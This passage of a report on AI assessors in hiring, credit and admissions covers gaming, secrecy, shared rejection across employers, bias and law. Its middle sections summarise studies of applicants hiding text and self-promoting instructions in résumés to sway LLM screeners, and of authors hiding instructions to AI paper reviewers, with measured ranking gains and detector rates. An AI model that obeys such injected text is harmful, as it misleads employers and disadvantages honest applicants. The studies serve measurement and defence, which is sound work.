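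Both admissions studies used human readers. An LLM assessor might reward the same essays if it has the preference for AI text that Xu and colleagues found. At Virginia Tech, where a person and an AI model both score the essays, polishing an essay with AI could lower the person's score and raise the model's.

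## Whether gaming can be kept in check

An employer or university that knows applicants are writing for its AI model can hide what the model rewards, look for signs of manipulation, or build a model that is harder to fool. Supporters think these defences can make gaming too difficult to be worthwhile. Sceptics expect applicants to find other ways to raise their scores, and expect the burden of stopping them to fall on somebody else.

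### Hiding the rule

The case for secrecy is that people who don't know a scoring rule can't tailor their behavior to it as precisely as CDO issuers did with the rating agency's software, or companies did with the published list of negative words. Hardt and colleagues note that fear of gaming is a common reason for keeping scoring rules secret, particularly in credit.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) don't think secrecy is reliable, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, they retell a case that Bloomberg reported in 2015. A fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study which loans a mobile lender approved, worked out its rule over several months, took $30,000 in one day and vanished.

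Employers that use LLMs can keep less of their assessment secret. An applicant who doesn't know the employer's instructions can still give a résumé and the job advert to the main commercial models, ask for a score, and revise. These scores are only a rough guide, because the employer's instructions also affect the result, but they may be good enough where the models reward similar features.

Secrecy can also make decisions less accurate. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) compare secret and public rules, both designed to account for gaming. They call the extra error under secrecy the "price of opacity" and give a condition under which it is above zero, meaning the assessor should publish its rule. For example, the school that wanted to admit families who started with more than 100 books set its bar at 150. If it hides the bar, a family with 110 books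 may buy none, and the school will reject a child it wanted.

Hiding the rule discourages improvement as well as gaming, because an applicant who doesn't know that a skill counts has less reason to learn it.

### Freelancers under a secret rating

*The Invisible Cage* (Rahman, 2021) describes how freelancers on an online labour platform behaved when they knew their rating but not what determined it. Rahman spent over three years interviewing freelancers, collecting records and observing the site as a registered user. The platform had introduced a rating algorithm and kept its criteria secret. Freelancers cared about the rating because it affected their access to clients.

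Some workers experimented with ways to improve their scores, while others did less on the platform. Their reactions depended on how successful they were, how much they relied on the platform for work, and whether their scores had fallen. Rahman calls their situation an "invisible cage", in which people cannot predict the criteria for success or how those criteria will change.

The secrecy made the rating hard to game, but it was just as much of an obstacle to freelancers who wanted to do better work. Some freelancers cut back, which is neither gaming nor improvement. Rahman's method can't show how much gaming the secrecy prevented or whether clients ended up with better freelancers. The findings do suggest that secrecy is hardest on people who depend on one assessor.

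### Paying people to fool an app

Björkegren and colleagues measured the value of secrecy in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Their app resembled those of Kenya's digital lenders, which use phone records to decide who gets a loan. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so the app paid people based on its predictions about them.

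Participants received a new challenge each week. In some weeks they earned a flat payment whatever they did, which showed how they normally used their phones. In others the app paid them for one kind of behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call (a shilling was worth about one US cent). The researchers used these weeks to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. In their model,

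change in behaviour = payment per action / cost of changing it

The estimated cost was 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls. If offered one cent per text or call, a typical participant would therefore send about 29 more texts a week but make only two more calls. Participants at the 90th percentile of ability to change their behaviour found it twice as easy as those at the 10th.

In the last part of the experiment, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people it judged to be, for example, high earners. It used one of two formulas. The standard formula relied on the behaviour that had best predicted income in the normal weeks. The robust formula also allowed for how people would respond, so it gave less weight to behaviour that was easy to change. For income, the standard formula deducted about 0.4 cents for every text sent, while the robust one deducted about 0.1 cents.

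Some participants knew only what the app was meant to predict. Björkegren and colleagues showed the others the formula in plain words, along with sliders for calculating what different behaviour would earn. The table gives the typical error in dollars, the gap between what the app paid people and what it would have paid if its predictions had been correct.

| | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
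|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | 3.78 | 4.64 |
| Robust formula | 3.71 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the standard formula raised its error by 23%. If an assessor switched to the robust formula at the same time as disclosing it, error would rise by only 9.3%. Across all the challenges together, the difference between the two disclosed formulas is unlikely to be due to chance, though the income challenge alone was too small to show it.

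A better formula removed over half of the damage from disclosure, but secrecy still gave the lowest errors, partly because people guessed badly at what the secret formula rewarded. When participants could see the formula, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour went towards what it rewarded, compared with 39% when it was secret. Most of these individual estimates were too imprecise to rely on, but the overall pattern fits the captions and self-descriptions that people produced for AI assessors they didn't understand.

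The experiment's conditions also favoured secrecy. Each challenge lasted a week, whereas the fraudster with 30 SIM cards had months, and nobody who had seen the formula for one trait later faced a secret challenge about the same trait. The result is good evidence that a secret rule is hard to game when it is new, but little evidence about whether it remains hard to game after longer use.

A weakness of the robust formula is that it requires knowing what each kind of gaming costs. Björkegren and colleagues measured these costs by paying people to change their behaviour. When they instead asked 171 people to predict the costs, the predictions correlated at only 0.30 with the measured ones. Costs can also change quickly. An employer's 2022 estimate of the effort behind a well-tailored cover letter would have been badly wrong a year later. These formulas also used at most three kinds of behaviour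 and explained very little of the variation in income, so a lender with hundreds of variables could get different results.

Many companies combine secrecy with retraining, updating the model after people have adapted to it. In one simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, a standard formula had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded. Retraining cut this to 1,491, but the next round put it back at about 4,200. Each new formula relied on behaviour that people had stopped manipulating, which gave them a reason to start again. The robust formula's error was 6.9. Björkegren and colleagues chose an example in which gaming does a lot of damage. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, retraining came close to the robust formula after about four rounds and then got worse.

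A company that retrains its model may not notice any of this. In the first simulation, every new formula looked accurate on the data used to fit it and failed only once people responded to it.

### Hidden text in résumés

Some jobseekers put text in their résumés that software can read but people can't see. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues give the first large count in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026). They searched 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, and flagged 2,030 (about 1%).

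In one of the two datasets, which runs from 2019 to 2025, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In both datasets, over 90% of the flagged résumés hid qualifications, mostly lists of skills, rather than commands to an AI model. Applicants were already doing this before employers had LLMs, presumably to get past software that searched for keywords.

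The true rate could be higher or lower than the researchers' estimate of 1%, which they treat as a lower bound. When they checked a sample of flagged résumés by hand, about 86% contained deliberately hidden text. The rest had harmless features such as watermarks or decorative lettering. If the same share holds throughout, about 280 of the 2,030 flagged applicants did nothing wrong. The researchers also checked 100 unflagged résumés and found no hidden text, but that sample is too small to rule out many missed cases. Even if 3% of unflagged résumés had hidden text, a sample of 100 would contain none about one time in 20.

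Hidden text in résumés is cheap to detect. Comparing what a person sees on the page with what the software extracts cost about $20 for the whole collection. General-purpose detectors, which look for suspicious wording, did badly because a hidden list of programming languages is worded like any other. Two of them caught 5% and 7% of known cases. A third caught most of them, but more than 99% of the résumés it flagged were false alarms.

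The fall in the rate of hidden text since 2024 may not mean that applicants are gaming less. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants have become more cautious as employers have become more aware of hidden text. A cautious applicant can list the same invented skill in visible text, where a detector for hidden text won't find it. The number of résumés with hidden text also kept growing in hireEZ's more recent data, because the total number of résumés grew faster than the rate fell.

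Zhang and colleagues didn't have the employers' decisions, so they don't know whether the hidden text helped anyone get an interview.

### An advantage that shrinks as it spreads

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, tested a different kind of manipulation, in which applicants add text that praises or promotes them without claiming any new qualification. They had two LLMs rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job. When all ten had the same experience and only one added such text, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved that applicant up about four places on average. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, moved the applicant up 0.6 places for a mild version of the text and 2.4 for a stronger one.

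The gain shrank as more applicants joined in, and had almost disappeared by the time about 80% of them were doing it. This would happen even if the model stayed just as easy to fool. Suppose k of the ten equal applicants manipulate, and the model puts all of them above the rest. They share the places from 1 to k, whereas their average place was 5.5 before. Their average gain is then

5.5 − (k + 1) / 2 = (10 − k) / 2

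which is 4.5 places for one applicant, one place for eight, and nothing for all ten. DeepSeek's four places were therefore close to the maximum.

Baxi and colleagues seem too generous in describing screening as more resilient when many applicants manipulate. If eight out of ten applicants manipulate successfully, the two honest ones rank ninth and tenth, about four places below where they would otherwise expect to be. Manipulation no longer brings much of an advantage, but applicants who refuse to take part fall behind. Law schools that considered giving up their brochures faced the same problem.

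The gain from manipulation shrinks as it spreads only because applicants compete for places in a ranking. If an employer passes everyone above a fixed score, every successful manipulator gets through, however many there are, and the recruiter has more applications to read. At the rate Zhang and colleagues found, manipulation is still rare enough to give a large advantage wherever it works.

Real differences between applicants gave some protection. In a second test, five applicants had ten years of experience and five had five years. The mild text hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's rankings. But when just one of the less experienced applicants used the stronger text, DeepSeek moved that applicant up 6.5 places on average. If the model otherwise ranked by experience, such an applicant would start in eighth place on average, so the text moved them past nearly all of the more experienced applicants.

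Employers with better models or several stages of screening may be less exposed. The invented résumés were also identical apart from experience, which makes any added sentence stand out. Most of the real hidden text consists of qualifications, which Baxi and colleagues didn't test, so nobody can yet combine the two studies to estimate how many people have gained an interview this way.

### What happened when AI joined peer review

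Scholarly publishing offers a better view of how each side responds to the other, because many papers, reviews and conference rules are public. Both the researchers who submit papers and those who review them now use AI. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 230 publications and institutional records, divided the process into six stages, and distinguished what researchers have observed from what is only plausible.

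| Stage | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| AI makes papers faster and cheaper to produce | Observed at large scale |
| AI takes on some of the reviewing | Observed at large scale |
| Authors manipulate AI reviewers | Observed, and reproduced in experiments |
| Conferences and publishers respond with rules and detection | Documented, but adopting a rule doesn't show that it works |
| Authors adapt to the new rules | Much less established |
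| Papers and reviews shape later AI systems | Much less established |

Plenty of evidence supports the early stages. Studies link the use of LLMs to more papers and more pressure on reviewers. AAAI, a large AI conference, ran an official trial of AI reviews for its 2026 meeting. Researchers have also found instructions to AI reviewers hidden in public manuscripts. Conferences have responded with rules on AI use, limits on submissions and tools to detect manipulation.

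There is least evidence on whether authors then found ways around those rules, which is the step an arms race depends on. Wang and colleagues say that single studies rarely follow a whole sequence of action, response and further adaptation. Where they connect two steps using separate studies, they present the link as a question for research. The same caution applies to hiring, where the fall in hidden text could be a response to detection, a change in who was applying, or the end of a fad.

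AI reviewers also respond to ordinary wording, which a ban on hidden instructions doesn't address. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 120 papers submitted to a major AI conference and had two advanced LLMs rewrite them in various styles, telling them to keep the scientific content. Five AI reviewers then scored the originals and the rewrites. Emphasizing the reported evidence more raised the overall score by an average of 0.29 points, and claiming novelty more cautiously lowered it by 0.35. Emphasis on the evidence changed the chance of a "weak accept" or better by an average of 13 percentage points.

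Telling the reviewers to be stricter lowered scores by 1.36 points but didn't consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to wording. If an employer tells its LLM to be tougher on applicants, the LLM may likewise lower everyone's scores but reward style as much as before.

These rewrites are not clearly gaming. A paper that presents its evidence more clearly is a better paper, and Wang and colleagues point out that a higher score for the same content isn't enough to distinguish clearer writing from manipulation. Some rewrites may also have changed the substance, because the experiment's automatic checks covered only features such as citations, equations and code. Further rounds of rewriting helped less and less after the second, and showing the writing model an AI review first didn't reliably produce a better score than another rewrite without one.

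*Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?* presents an economic model in which partial detection of manipulation can help sustain peer review. Human referees can save effort by handing their work to an AI, but if the AI is poor and every referee does this, the review system collapses. When there is a moderate chance of detecting manipulation, only authors with weak papers attempt it. Referees can then learn something about a paper from a detected attempt, and they go back to reading some papers themselves.

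This would carry over to hiring only if the applicants manipulating the assessment were the weak ones. Zhang and colleagues had no measure of ability, but hidden text was slightly more common among applicants with master's degrees than among those with bachelor's degrees, which doesn't suggest that only the least qualified use it.

### What employers do and who pays for it

Employers have responded partly by putting people back into the hiring process. Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026) reports a survey by Greenhouse, a hiring software company, of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in the United States, Britain, Ireland, Germany and Australia. More than half had added a human interview, which slows down hiring. About two-fifths said AI interviews had helped them find strong candidates they might otherwise have missed, so many employers seem to want both human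 and AI interviews. Greenhouse sells products for this market, and the survey doesn't show whether the added interviews led to better hires.

An interview is harder to game than a résumé because the candidate has to answer in person, but it brings back some of the work that AI screening was supposed to remove. If an employer gives 20 candidates for one job a half-hour interview each, the interviews take ten hours of staff time and ten hours of candidates' time. The employer can then make a better-informed choice, but 19 of the candidates will not get the job. Candidates who have to take unpaid time off work also lose wages, unlike those who can fit the interview into a working day at home.

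Detection harms a smaller group, the applicants it wrongly flags. HireEZ now uses detectors from the study in its products. At the rates Zhang and colleagues found, the cheaper one would flag about 10,000 in every million résumés, and about 1,400 of those would belong to applicants who had hidden nothing. An applicant whose template contains an odd watermark could be turned down for job after job without learning why. HireEZ could avoid most of these mistakes by acting only when two different detectors agree. The researchers checked 100 résumés that both detectors had flagged, and all were genuine cases, but this rule would miss nearly three in ten of the real cases that the two detectors find between them.

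Extra interviews don't help applicants the software has already rejected. If an applicant with invented skills takes the last place on a shortlist, an interviewer may well find out and reject them. But the honest applicant who ranked next still won't get a call unless the recruiter goes back to the list.

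## Whether shared assessors reject the same people everywhere

An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer can apply to the next, but this helps much less if both use the same assessor. In the five-firm example, sharing an assessor raised a qualified applicant's chance of failing everywhere from 1% to 40%. Real assessors fall somewhere between independent and identical, and researchers have begun to measure where.

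### Four million applications through one vendor

The best evidence comes from pymetrics, the vendor of game-based tests. It gave Bommasani and colleagues records of 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under their agreement, pymetrics couldn't veto the findings. Each applicant had an ID number, so the researchers could follow each person across employers.

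Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% failed the pymetrics test for all four. Of those who applied to ten, 4% failed all ten. Some people would fail everywhere through bad luck even if every decision were independent, so Bommasani and colleagues calculated how many to expect. If an applicant tries k positions, and r is the share of applicants that each position turns down, independence implies

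chance of rejection everywhere = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

They calculated this for the positions each person had applied to, then averaged the results across everyone who had made the same number of applications. It is like sending a different person to each position and counting how often all of them are rejected.

The observed rate was above this baseline for every number of applications. Pymetrics rejected roughly 42% to 50% of applicants, depending on the averaging method. If rejections were independent at those rates, 3% to 6% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four, and at most 0.1% of those who applied to ten would be rejected from all ten. Between four and ten applications, the share rejected everywhere fell by only about 14% with each extra application, compared with the 50% to 58% expected under independence.

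The 4% figure for ten applications represents only about 20 people, because about 84% of applicants applied only once and just 522 applied exactly ten times. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2.5% to 6%, which is still far above the baseline. A bigger worry is that people who find a job stop applying, so those who reach a tenth application may include more people who consistently score low on the games.

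### Running the same people through every model

Bommasani and colleagues avoided that problem with a simulation. They asked pymetrics to run the stored game results of 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through its other models. This worked for 939 people and 495 models. Nobody failed all 495, and the least successful person passed 52.

Nobody applies for 495 jobs either, so the researchers then limited each person to models that had assessed someone who shared an application with that person. This left an average of 145 models per person, from which they picked at random. It took 25 applications for the share of people who failed everywhere to fall below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent. The risk differs widely between people. The person who passed 52 models would still have about a 6% chance of failing everywhere after applying to 25 positions picked at random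 from all 495.

No one could run this test on human recruiters, because they may judge the same person differently on another day. Hedden and Raghavan argue that a shared algorithm might make discrimination easier to find, and the simulation gives their argument some support. But the simulation was possible only because the vendor cooperated.

### Why the comparison with 108 firms is weak

Bommasani and colleagues also looked for repeated rejection where employers didn't share a vendor. They used an experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies between 2019 and 2021. The results fitted independence closely. Among fictitious applicants with four applications, the baseline predicted that 33% would hear from nobody, and 29% did. With fifteen applications, the prediction was 1.6% and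 the result 1.9%. (These rates are higher than at pymetrics because the companies contacted only about a quarter of applicants.)

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, presents the contrast as a sign that concentration among vendors matters. But the comparison is weak evidence for this, because Kline and his colleagues deliberately made their résumés about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Even if 108 recruiters agreed perfectly about which real applicants were good, they would have no reason to keep rejecting the same fictitious ones.

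The experiment does suggest that those companies didn't share a strong prejudice. Bommasani and colleagues treated two résumés as the same applicant if they matched on name, age group, club memberships and some other details. If most of the companies had disliked the same details, some of these applicants would have failed far more often than chance predicts.

In the pymetrics data, the same people fail repeatedly more often than chance would predict, but this doesn't show that those people would have done better with 156 separate vendors or with human recruiters.

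The researchers also don't know whom the employers interviewed or hired, since passing the test only puts an applicant in front of a recruiter. Some employers sorted scores into three or five bands instead of using a single cut-off, so a score below 0.5 may not always have meant rejection. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that getting past a filter is worth much to someone who doesn't then get the job. The results also come from tests based on games, and an LLM that reads résumés could produce more repeated rejection or less.

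### Racial gaps that an average conceals

American regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. They may investigate a hiring test if one group's pass rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's and the gap is too large to be due to chance. Across all pymetrics applications, 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants passed. The ratio is 0.90, which is above the 80% threshold, and pymetrics's own researchers had earlier reported a similar result.

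But regulators apply the rule to each job separately, and so did Bommasani and colleagues. Of the 772 positions with enough data, 82 (10.6%) fell below the threshold for Black applicants. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions fell below the threshold, and these positions received 15% of applications from Asian applicants. If applications from both groups to these positions had passed at the rate of the most successful group, about 41,000 more would have got through.

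For example, suppose a vendor screens for ten jobs of equal size and passes 60% of White applicants for each. It passes 57% of Black applicants for nine of the jobs but only 40% for the tenth. Its overall pass rate for Black applicants is 55.3%, which is 0.92 times the White rate, while the ratio for the tenth job is 0.67. In a different example from Stanford HAI, a tool favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely recommends them for finance jobs, and the two patterns cancel out in the overall rate. Pymetrics' results probably involved little cancelling of this kind, because only four positions fell below the threshold for White applicants.

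The models received no names or photographs, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. In Smith (2026), *Q&A*, Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, guesses that the way people play the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures appetite for risk by having players inflate balloons, and that appetite may differ between someone living in poverty and someone who has never gone hungry. Bana adds that the models learned from each employer's current staff, who probably weren't very diverse. The study can't test either explanation. Lichtenberg (2026), *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reports that pymetrics's owner, Harver, didn't respond to a request for comment.

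A gap of this size doesn't prove illegal discrimination, because an employer may be able to show that the test serves a business need. About 60% of applicants did not give their race, which left many positions with too few applicants of known race to check for a gap. The researchers think they undercounted the affected positions as a result.

Auditors of LLMs usually look for racial bias by changing the name on a résumé. Roy and colleagues did this with names that suggest race, ethnicity or Indian caste, and found little or no bias in the four LLMs they tested. This method wouldn't reveal a disparity like the one at pymetrics, which arose without any names.

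### What post-training does to agreement

Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to predict the next word, into an assistant. The developer shows the model examples of good answers, teaches it which of two answers people prefer, and rewards it for solving tasks whose answers a computer can check. Bone and colleagues compared ten LLMs before and after this stage to see where the models' agreement about applicants comes from.

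In each test, the researchers gave a model a vacancy and two short profiles and asked it which person to interview. They built the profiles from real data on 76 occupations and changed one person's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, gender or age. Every model judged each version 20 times, with the profiles in reverse order half the time.

A person counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more often than not. By this measure, the base models excluded 5.6% of people and the post-trained models excluded 17.3%. If a coin toss had decided which person each model favoured, about 1% of people would have been excluded. If all ten models had always favoured the same person, close to half would have been excluded, because every comparison has a loser. The post-trained models therefore agreed much more often than chance would predict, but far from always.

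The rise is weak evidence of how hiring has changed, because employers have no reason to screen applicants with a base model. An applicant is also more likely to lose ten times against the same rival than against a different set of applicants at each of ten employers. The exclusion rate also depends a great deal on the form of the question. When the post-trained models rated one person at a time from 1 to 10, the rate was between 47% and 55% for different groups.

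Bone and colleagues split the models' agreement into two parts. The first was agreement about how a different name or graduation date should change the choice. The second was agreement about the person after averaging over all versions of the name and date, which can't come from either detail. After post-training, the average correlation between two models rose by 0.09 for the first part and 0.38 for the second, so most of the new agreement had nothing to do with demographic details.

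Better matching on skills probably explains a good deal of it. Differences in how well the two people's job titles, skills and degrees fitted the vacancy explained 9% of the variation in the base models' choices and 17% after post-training. But the researchers measured fit by how closely the profile's wording matched the vacancy's, which isn't the same as being good at the job, since anyone can copy skills from an advert. Most of the variation remains unexplained, and some could come from quirks the models share.

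Post-training also increased bias against older applicants. It lowered the interview chances of people aged 45 or over by a further 3.6 percentage points relative to people aged 35 or under. Eight of the ten models shifted in this direction. As a result, 20.1% of the older profiles were excluded, compared with 14.5% of the younger ones. There was no such consistent shift for race or gender, and most post-trained models slightly favoured Black and female applicants.

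The developer of one model family, Olmo, has published versions from each stage of post-training. The first stage, training on examples of good answers, roughly doubled the age penalty, from 5 to 10 points, and brought the largest increase in the weight the model gave to matching skills. In later stages, the age penalty stayed about the same while matching kept improving, which suggests that the two don't have to rise together. However, this is only one model. The profiles also listed a single job title, so a model might have taken an early graduation date as a sign of a slow career, as some human recruiters would.

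### Models that make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at questions that two models both got wrong, because agreement on a correct answer is no cause for concern. On one set of multiple-choice tests, taken by 71 LLMs, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On a second set, taken by 349 LLMs, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

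Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when they came from different companies. One possible reason is that the mistakes good models make tend to be on questions with one especially plausible wrong answer. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, since two models that both gave the right answer would be counted as sharing an error.

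*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same pattern in AI models that grade work against written criteria. LLMs and another type of AI judge made overlapping errors, even with the vendors' more advanced models. Possible causes included reading the criteria too literally, shared training data and a tendency not to give top marks, but the data couldn't separate them.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 LLMs rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and compared some of the ratings with their own. They defined a model's error as

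error = model's rating − human rating

The errors of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates how much the models share, because both errors are measured against the same subjective human rating. If two models made unrelated mistakes that were as large, on average, as the human rater's, subtracting the same human rating from both would still produce a correlation of 0.5.

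The researchers then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms all used the same LLM, 75% of applicants would get no interview. If each firm used an LLM picked at random, about 20% would get none, still far more than the 0.3% expected if the firms ranked applicants independently. Some of that 20% may have been unsuited to the job.

### How much of the agreement is about merit

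LLMs disagree more than one might expect from these correlations. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three LLMs disagreed on the final judgment for 39% of résumés, partly because GPT-5.1 gave higher marks than the other two. Differences in leniency help an applicant only when employers use a fixed pass mark, because leniency doesn't change how applicants rank.

Agreement also isn't good evidence of accuracy. For *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built sets of résumés in which they knew who was better qualified. Many LLMs couldn't consistently pick the better candidate. When two candidates were equally qualified, the models often chose one instead of calling it a tie. If several models favor the same candidate in such a case, their agreement is based on something other than merit. Wording and structure could be part of it, since Chen and Xiao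 found that LLMs' decisions change with how a résumé presents the same qualifications.

Most of the agreement between LLMs seems to be about qualifications, or at least about how they look on paper, since names and dates played only a small part in Bone and colleagues' results. In Kim and colleagues' simulated market, firms got the best-rated staff when they used each AI company's newest LLM, even though those models agreed with each other more than randomly chosen ones did. But shared errors on questions with known answers are too common to dismiss, and the penalty for age is a clear shared error in hiring itself. That penalty matters most to people near the cut-off, because a small push in the same direction from every model can decide their outcome.

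For pymetrics, there isn't enough evidence to estimate, even roughly, how much of the repeated rejection was error. Some of it must be, because one bad session of games counted with every employer until the stored results expired. How much this matters depends on how much a person's results vary between sessions. Bommasani and colleagues didn't measure that variation or how good the applicants were.

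### Credit and admissions

There is less evidence on credit. Public records of American mortgage applications include each lender's decision and its reasons for refusing, but they don't identify borrowers, so researchers can't use them to count the people whom every lender turned down. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) instead used the records to test for a shared bias. It had several small LLMs give reasons for refusing real applications and compared these with the lenders' own reasons. The overlap was low, from 0.21 to 0.40 on a scale where 1 means identical reasons.

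The experiment also took applications from mostly minority areas and changed the neighbourhood to a White one. Three of the models tended to add reasons the lender hadn't given when the application kept its original neighbourhood. The difference was small, and two of the three were versions of Meta's Llama, so their results aren't independent of each other. A fourth model showed no such difference.

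Better evidence, from university admissions, points the other way. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university in 2021–22. They built two models that used the same information and were about equally accurate, but were trained on slightly different past records. Each model placed applicants in one of ten bands, and the two models' bands differed for over 70% of applicants. Similar models can therefore rate the same applicant differently, although many of these differences may have been only a single band.

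Admissions officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random. Showing officers the more favourable score made no meaningful difference to an applicant's chance of admission, even when the models disagreed widely. This suggests that people can stop a model's arbitrary judgments from deciding who gets in. But the officers read every application, and the university set no minimum score. Applicants don't have that protection when an employer receives 2,404 applications for a job and opens only those that score above a threshold.

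A shared bias can also help people who usually lose out. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (2025), every LLM tested strongly favoured applicants who were the first in their family to attend college or who qualified for a fee waiver, whereas real admissions often disfavour them. The models also modestly favoured applicants from private schools and richer areas. Whether the stronger preference is an error depends on what the university wants, but universities that let different LLMs decide could all end up with it without having chosen it.

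### What applicants can do

The obvious response is to apply for more jobs, and Bana advises people to apply widely. How much this helps depends on how similar the assessors are. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, making 30 applications instead of one made someone about seven times as likely to find a job if firms ranked applicants at random, but only about twice as likely if all the firms used the same LLM. This fits Peng and Garg's theory that the number of applications matters less when firms share an assessor.

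Bana points out that applying again through the same vendor may not lead to a new evaluation. An applicant who keeps being rejected after one set of games would do better to try employers that use a different test, or to wait until the stored results expire. Avoiding a repeat of the same assessment is easier with games than with LLMs, because applicants can recognise a test they have taken before but usually can't tell which model read their résumé.

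Older applicants could leave out their graduation date, the only sign of age in Bone and colleagues' profiles. Nobody has shown that this works on a full résumé, where a long list of jobs also suggests the applicant's age. Some employers' forms also ask for the date.

Applying widely is also less useful when everyone does it. Stanford HAI reports that companies receive nearly three times as many applications for entry-level jobs as in 2022, which gives them more reason to use software to reject applicants. Bana also suggests asking acquaintances for a referral, which can sometimes bypass the screening. That works best for people who already know someone at the company.

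## What law and the design of assessments can change

Applicants can apply to more jobs or find someone to refer them, but changing the AI assessor is up to legislators, courts and the organisations that use it. Laws so far mostly cover discrimination and explaining decisions. Few provisions address gaming, and almost none address many employers relying on the same model.

### The EU's high-risk list

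The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, sets strict requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, assess people's creditworthiness, or decide who gets into a school or university. Companies that sell such systems will have to manage their risks, check their training data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Employers will have to tell applicants when they use one, and an applicant harmed by a decision will be able to ask what part the system played in it.

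None of these duties applies yet, so nobody can say whether the rules work. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment passed that year, moved the date to 2 December 2027 (European Parliament, *AI Act* timeline). One reason was a lack of technical standards. The European Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By late October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the amendment only postponed them.

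Even once the Act's requirements are in force, they will apply to each system separately. A vendor will have to meet the same requirements whether its model screens applicants for one employer or a thousand, so the Act could reduce each system's errors without reducing how often those errors fall on the same people.

### When a score counts as the decision

EU data protection law already restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that seriously affect someone. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract, as the National Law Review explains. The court rejected the argument of SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, that it only calculated scores and the banks made the decisions. If the court had accepted it,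 an applicant would have had nobody to ask about a score, since the bank doesn't know how the bureau reached it and the bureau would have had no duty to explain.

The same reasoning could apply to a vendor whose hiring scores employers usually follow, though the Court hasn't ruled on such a case. Applying it would put the duty on the vendor that all those employers use.

The second ruling, from February 2025, concerned an Austrian who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, and handing over the algorithm isn't enough. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* adds that it may be appropriate to say how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.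 If the company claims the details are a trade secret, it must show them to a court or regulator, which decides what the person can see.

Both rulings are in force, and at least one assessor, SCHUFA, has changed its scoring. In 2026 it introduced a score based on 12 published criteria, which people can check for themselves.

### Suing the vendor instead of the employer

Under the doctrine of disparate impact, American federal law can prohibit a hiring practice that disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software, and all of them rejected him. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. Judge Rita Lin let part of the case go ahead in July 2024, on the theory that employers had delegated some of their hiring to Workday, which would make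 it their agent and subject to the same laws.

In May 2025 Lin allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday objected that employers used its software in different ways. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) answers that the recommendation system could still be a "unified policy", because all these applicants allegedly had to compete on unequal terms. One employer's rejections may be too few to reveal a pattern, but a case against the vendor can pool rejections from many employers. Mobley's complaint also alleges that Workday's platform connected employers to pymetrics, so the two companies may have assessed some of the same applicants.

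Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that in June 2026 Lin also let stand a claim that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of disability. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology assesses only qualifications.

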